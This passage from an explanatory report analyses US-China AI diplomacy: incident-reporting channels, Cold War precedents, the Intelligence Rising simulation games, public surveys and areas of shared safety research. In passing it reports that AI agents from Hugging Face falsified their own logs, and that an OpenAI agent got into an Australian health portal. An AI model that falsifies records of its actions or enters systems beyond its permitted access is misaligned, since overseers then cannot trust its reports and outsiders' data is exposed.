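None of these agreements is old enough to test whether rivals keep them, but the record of an older channel is discouraging. In August 2022 China suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but have seldom used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Washington and Moscow kept their hotline open through much worse crises. Beijing treated its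 own as a favour it could withdraw, and so cut it off when a misunderstanding was most dangerous. The American and Chinese defence departments are trying again, and a working group on crisis communication met for the first time on November 2–3.

The opposite claim, that rivalry creates the need for agreement, is also partly true. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health portal, probably few people suspected an American attack. If the same agent had got into a Chinese portal, people would have suspected one at once. Friendly countries could handle such an incident with a phone call between cybersecurity agencies, but rivals need a channel prepared in advance.

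### What a channel is worth without limits

War on the Rocks argues that the September agreement should be judged as a confidence-building measure, because it does not restrain AI or change the balance of power. Some such measures from the Cold War are encouraging. American leaders used the hotline to Moscow, set up in 1963, to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to avoid incidents at sea. The two governments agreed in 1987 to set up centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election, although a warning does not necessarily change behaviour.

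Such agreements sometimes fail. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Negotiators can also come to value talks for their own sake and lose sight of what the talks were meant to prevent. Still, a state that breaks an agreed practice gives the others some early warning that its intentions have changed.

A government that has launched a cyberattack could use an AI incident channel to call it an accident. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in a hospital's computers and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington then reports an accident. If Washington always reports accidents but would also report a quarter of its attacks as accidents, China should raise its estimate of the chance of an accident to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. If Washington would report every attack as an accident, the message is worthless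 and the estimate should stay at 50%.

Such lies would be harder to tell if the other side could examine evidence. The obvious evidence is the agent's own logs, but the Hugging Face agents falsified theirs, and accurate logs may reveal how a system works. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two countries protect sensitive information. The transparency-security trade-off therefore applies even at the second rung of the ladder, in a mild form.

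A channel that works only some of the time still seems worth having, because it takes so little effort and might prevent a war started by mistake. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for each government explaining how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. These explanations would do nothing about a race in which both countries cut corners on safety, but they might help convince each government that the other fears the same accident, which better chips and satellites cannot do.

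### Other explanations for the same events

Accidents and trade, as well as rivalry, affected the 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing. The summer's accidents gave both governments a reason to want a communication channel, much as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to the hotline of 1963. Nobody can say whether the two governments would have agreed on one without the accidents. The AI talks also grew out of trade consultations, and a tariff truce was due to run out on January 10, 2027. China could restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals, and the United States could restrict exports of chips, so both had reasons unrelated to AI to be agreeable in the AI talks.

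Personal diplomacy may have mattered even more. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other leader, and analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* saw this warmth as a way to slow the American controls. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump's party had just lost both chambers of Congress, and James Chen of Tamkang University in Taiwan thought Trump needed a success. If the dialogue lapses under a new president, it will be hard to tell whether rivalry ended it or whether it had depended on Xi and Trump personally.

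Within about five months, the accidents made an agreement more valuable, the trade truce and the friendship made one easier to reach, and the chip rule made it harder again. One small agreement followed, which is not enough evidence to tell how much each of these contributed.

There is no pair of leading AI powers that are not rivals, so the closest comparison is with allies. The United States, Britain and the EU signed a Council of Europe convention on AI in 2024 that is legally binding on those who ratify it, and allies test each other's models, so friendlier governments have cooperated more than Washington and Beijing have. But the convention exempts national security and does not limit how capable a model may be. Allies have not agreed to slow AI down either, partly because they expect China would not join them.

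## What simulation games, surveys and experts add

The United States and China have negotiated over AI too few times for researchers to tell which pressures decide the outcome. Researchers can run a simulated race dozens of times, or ask thousands of people the same question, and compare the results, but they are not observing a government at work in either case.

### Forty-three simulated races

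In 2018, researchers from Cambridge and Oxford began developing Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose policies and decide which AI research to fund without seeing each other's choices, and they can keep their moves secret. They are racing to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys such a system, a roll of the dice usually decides whether it is safe.

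Most games had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and student groups. Five larger games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many members worry about AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training for such work. Players met in person in Britain, the United States, continental Europe and Singapore, but never in China.

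Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players agreed to slow AI down or develop it jointly in "few" of the games, but they give no count. In those games, at least one team with strong research capacity usually cheated. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team delayed a finished system over safety worries, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

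The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on treaties with strict verification. Talks that began near the end of a game usually failed. Cooperation also tended to require governments to take control of their companies or partner with them, because a company could otherwise secretly break its government's promise. The facilitators came to believe that rivals often need a guarantee that the winner will leave the loser's political system alone. Without one, the loser may see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence. The facilitators concede that it is hard to say what would stop a winner from breaking the guarantee.

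The high rate of cheating fits the claim that rivals can reach agreements but have trouble keeping them. However, some of these results follow from the rules. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator asks each one in secret whether it will cheat, and makes cheating harder if the players put effort into verification, so verification was bound to help. The facilitators also designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they completed written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Their account is better evidence of how an agreement might fail than of how often agreements would fail.

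Players may have been more or less cautious than governments would be. Most knew more about the dangers of AI than an average minister does, which should have made them more cautious. But games lasted less than five hours on average, and nobody's career or country was at stake. Players also probably knew when a session was about to end, after which nobody could punish them for cheating, whereas governments rarely have such a clear deadline.

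Stereotypes may also have influenced the players. They usually portrayed China as more consistent than the United States in reducing risk, and the election of a Republican president usually damaged trust between the two countries. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, and even the Americans had trouble switching between playing presidents of different parties. In reality, a Republican president agreed to the AI incident channel with China in 2026.

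### Does talk of a race change minds?

Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who criticised Amodei's plan, argues that the language of an AI race is deepening mistrust and changing how officials, companies and the public in both countries understand their relationship. Researchers could test part of this claim with an experiment in which they describe the same research to all participants, call it a race only when describing it to a randomly chosen half, and then ask everyone about cooperation.

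Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, came fairly close to this in a survey of Americans. But they told everyone, including the control group, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three versions of a short news article. One version quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

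Everyone then responded to two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the race worse. The other was that the United States should "work hard to cooperate with China", even if it had to give up some of its advantages, for example by committing to common safety standards.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the survey, reports that people on average weakly agreed with both investing more in military AI and cooperating. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so support for military AI barely predicted support for cooperation. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The other articles changed little, and none clearly increased support for cooperation. Perhaps the official's call to stay ahead had no effect because all respondents had already read about an arms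 race. The survey cannot show whether the word "race" matters, because every respondent saw it.

In the survey reported in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 Americans rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. About 72% gave a score of at least 6, and 37% gave a 10. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical. People more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, which suggests that the worry is mostly about China rather than AI.

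Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026. It found that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all. The two polls used different scales, so Pew's lower figure does not mean that enthusiasm had fallen. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call leadership extremely or very important (54% against 34%). Three times as many people thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was.

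RAND concludes that Americans share the White House's view of AI as a competition the country must win. Its questions don't fully support that conclusion, because neither RAND nor Pew asked people what they would give up to lead. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents often wanted both to compete and to cooperate, so a wish to lead is weak evidence of opposition to a safety agreement.

The best recent data from outside the United States come from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Each person chose between pairs of imaginary rules for AI at work, in policing and in war. The rules varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people or promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.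 This let Lundgren and Tallberg estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

Across all seven countries, people chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, though the preference for safety in China was too small to be statistically significant. The preference for international rules was much weaker, at roughly 3 percentage points. It appeared in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa, but not in the two leading AI powers. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

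Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading countries have less to gain from international rules. Rivalry would produce the same pattern, but so might many other differences between the two large countries and the other five, and the survey did not mention a race. A preference for national rules is also compatible with an agreement, because the United States and China could each regulate their own companies to the same standard.

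People who fear AI may still support its military use. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that some of these people consider military AI a strategic necessity. This correlation does not show that fear creates support.

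It also contrasts with the effect of the Musk article, which made people less keen on military AI. This may be because Musk presented the race itself as the danger, while someone who fears AI in general may be thinking of an enemy's AI. If so, officials who want public support for an agreement would do better to warn about accidents that hurt both countries than about what the other side might build.

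None of this shows that voters would stop an American president from signing a safety agreement. Negotiators may also think differently from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others.

### Safety research that rivals could share

Technical experts have tried to identify the kinds of cooperation that would be least dangerous for the countries involved. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by 22 researchers, considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm. The table summarises its answers for four areas.

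| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Rarely | Rarely, if both sides already know the facts in question | Possibly, about chips and data centres | Hidden flaws could let a state fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable, by leaving out sensitive topics | Little, though states can bend standards to suit themselves |
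| Shared infrastructure | Possibly, because ordinary AI research can use the same tools | Less likely, because every partner has access | Possibly, about existing national systems | Misuse of shared computers, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Possibly, by sharing ways to bring out a model's full ability | Yes, in fields such as cyberattacks | Joint tests may give partners access to models |

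A joint project to develop better ways of measuring how much computing power a country has used to train a model would do almost nothing to make models more capable. It would not help a rival much either, provided that the measurements only confirmed what the country had already declared. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph each other's territory from the air with sensors of an agreed resolution.

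Secrecy is harder to protect, because engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to build a reliable meter into it, and people who test the method in a data centre could learn about the centre's security systems. A partner might also plant a flaw that would later let it cheat unnoticed. The researchers suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults, which would make sabotage harder to hide.

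They judge cooperation to be easier on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but do not rank the areas further. Technical help that passes most of these tests has a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, and both countries wanted to avoid an accident.

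The assessment relies on the researchers' judgement rather than measurements, and it does not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. None of the 22 researchers lists a Chinese institution, and Chinese officials might worry about different secrets. Rivals can also develop a verification method together more easily than they can let each other use it, so a government could join the research and still refuse inspectors.

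The same questions can help sort proposals in AI for science. Suppose the United States and China agreed that gene-synthesis companies must all verify their customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. This rule would not improve anyone's AI models or help one country's laboratories more than the other's. It would also expose few secrets if the companies kept orders confidential. The rule is essentially a shared protocol, so it belongs with the easier forms of cooperation.

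A shared set of test orders would be riskier, because a hostile partner could use it to find gaps in the other country's screening. Jointly developing an AI model to recognise unfamiliar dangerous sequences would also raise concerns, since a model that can judge how harmful a sequence is might help someone design a harmful one. The two governments could instead agree on what share of test orders companies must catch, and let each country run its own secret tests. This would avoid exposing the test orders to the other country, but the governments would trust each other somewhat less because neither would know how demanding the other's tests were.

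### What contact between scientists has produced

American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Rivalry between the governments has not ended scientific contact, but universities can cooperate for reasons that have little to do with diplomacy, such as a colleague's expertise.

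Some of this contact aims to influence governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese scientists, who have issued several joint statements. At a meeting in Venice, they named verification as a promising subject for joint research. Participants in these "track-II" dialogues do not negotiate on behalf of their governments, which makes it easier for them to agree, and they probably favour cooperation already. Their joint statements are useful because they show that experts from rival countries can describe a danger in the same words, but they are weak evidence of what those countries' governments would accept.

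Governments have come closest to this approach with a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Britain led the work, and thirty countries took part, including the United States and China, along with the EU and the UN. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The report gives diplomats a common account of the evidence but does not commit any country to act on it.

National AI safety institutes have done more practical work, though mostly among friendly countries. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. The international network of institutes also tried joint testing, using software from Britain and Singapore. China's absence from the network's first meeting fits the view that testing is one of the harder things for rivals to share.

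Common practices can also spread without joint work. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading AI developers promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. A think tank under China's industry ministry published a separate set of safety commitments, which 17 Chinese companies signed. If both sets of promises developed into similar rules, the two countries would have something close to a shared protocol without having signed an agreement, though neither would know for sure whether the other enforced it.

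It is hard to tell how much the scientists have influenced governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* recommended a common definition of an AI incident, and in 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. But officials would have thought of the idea anyway after that summer's accidents, and the two governments have not published a definition.

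### Alternatives to arms control

Many security experts doubt that traditional arms control can work for advanced AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for Perry World House and RAND, discusses what governments could do instead. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people.

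Vaynman and Volpe, who put AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example with verifiable watermarks, different hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for compliant products and exclude other companies from their markets.

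The cartel avoids having to inspect everything, but a military that wants to hide a system has no commercial reason to label it. China's membership would also be difficult, because a cartel without China would resemble an American alliance, and including China would require the two rivals to agree on the labels and on who enforces them. The plan also does little about the dangers of AI for science, because a correctly labelled civilian biology model could still help someone make a pathogen. The plan might be more useful for the understanding on military decisions that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, since outsiders would at least know which systems the understanding covered.

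Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether governments should try to slow the race. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which states do not know what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could shorten that period and give states a common understanding of the risks. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. He argues that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will become more serious as AI improves. He wants basic standards, verification and incentives to comply.

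Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which competitors usually avoid. The collection's editors point out that the pressure to compete could make transparency less likely. Brundage's proposal needs the same checks that rivals have found hard to accept. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers that Kreps and Brundage fear.

Another contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power safely attack another. Submarines, decoys and other defences would leave too much uncertainty, and nobody could test a surprise attack in advance. He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. If governments accepted this view, agreement would be easier, because they would fear losing the race less and the main danger would threaten both countries equally.

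But Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that governments act on what they believe. Leaders who wrongly expect a rival's AGI to disarm them might attack to prevent it, much as players did in Intelligence Rising. Mueller describes three ways to discourage such an attack: protecting AI facilities so that an attack would fail, threatening retaliation, and rewarding restraint, for example with openness or shared technology. A government could protect its facilities without its rival's consent, and although sharing technology would need some cooperation, neither side would have to accept a limit on what it could build.
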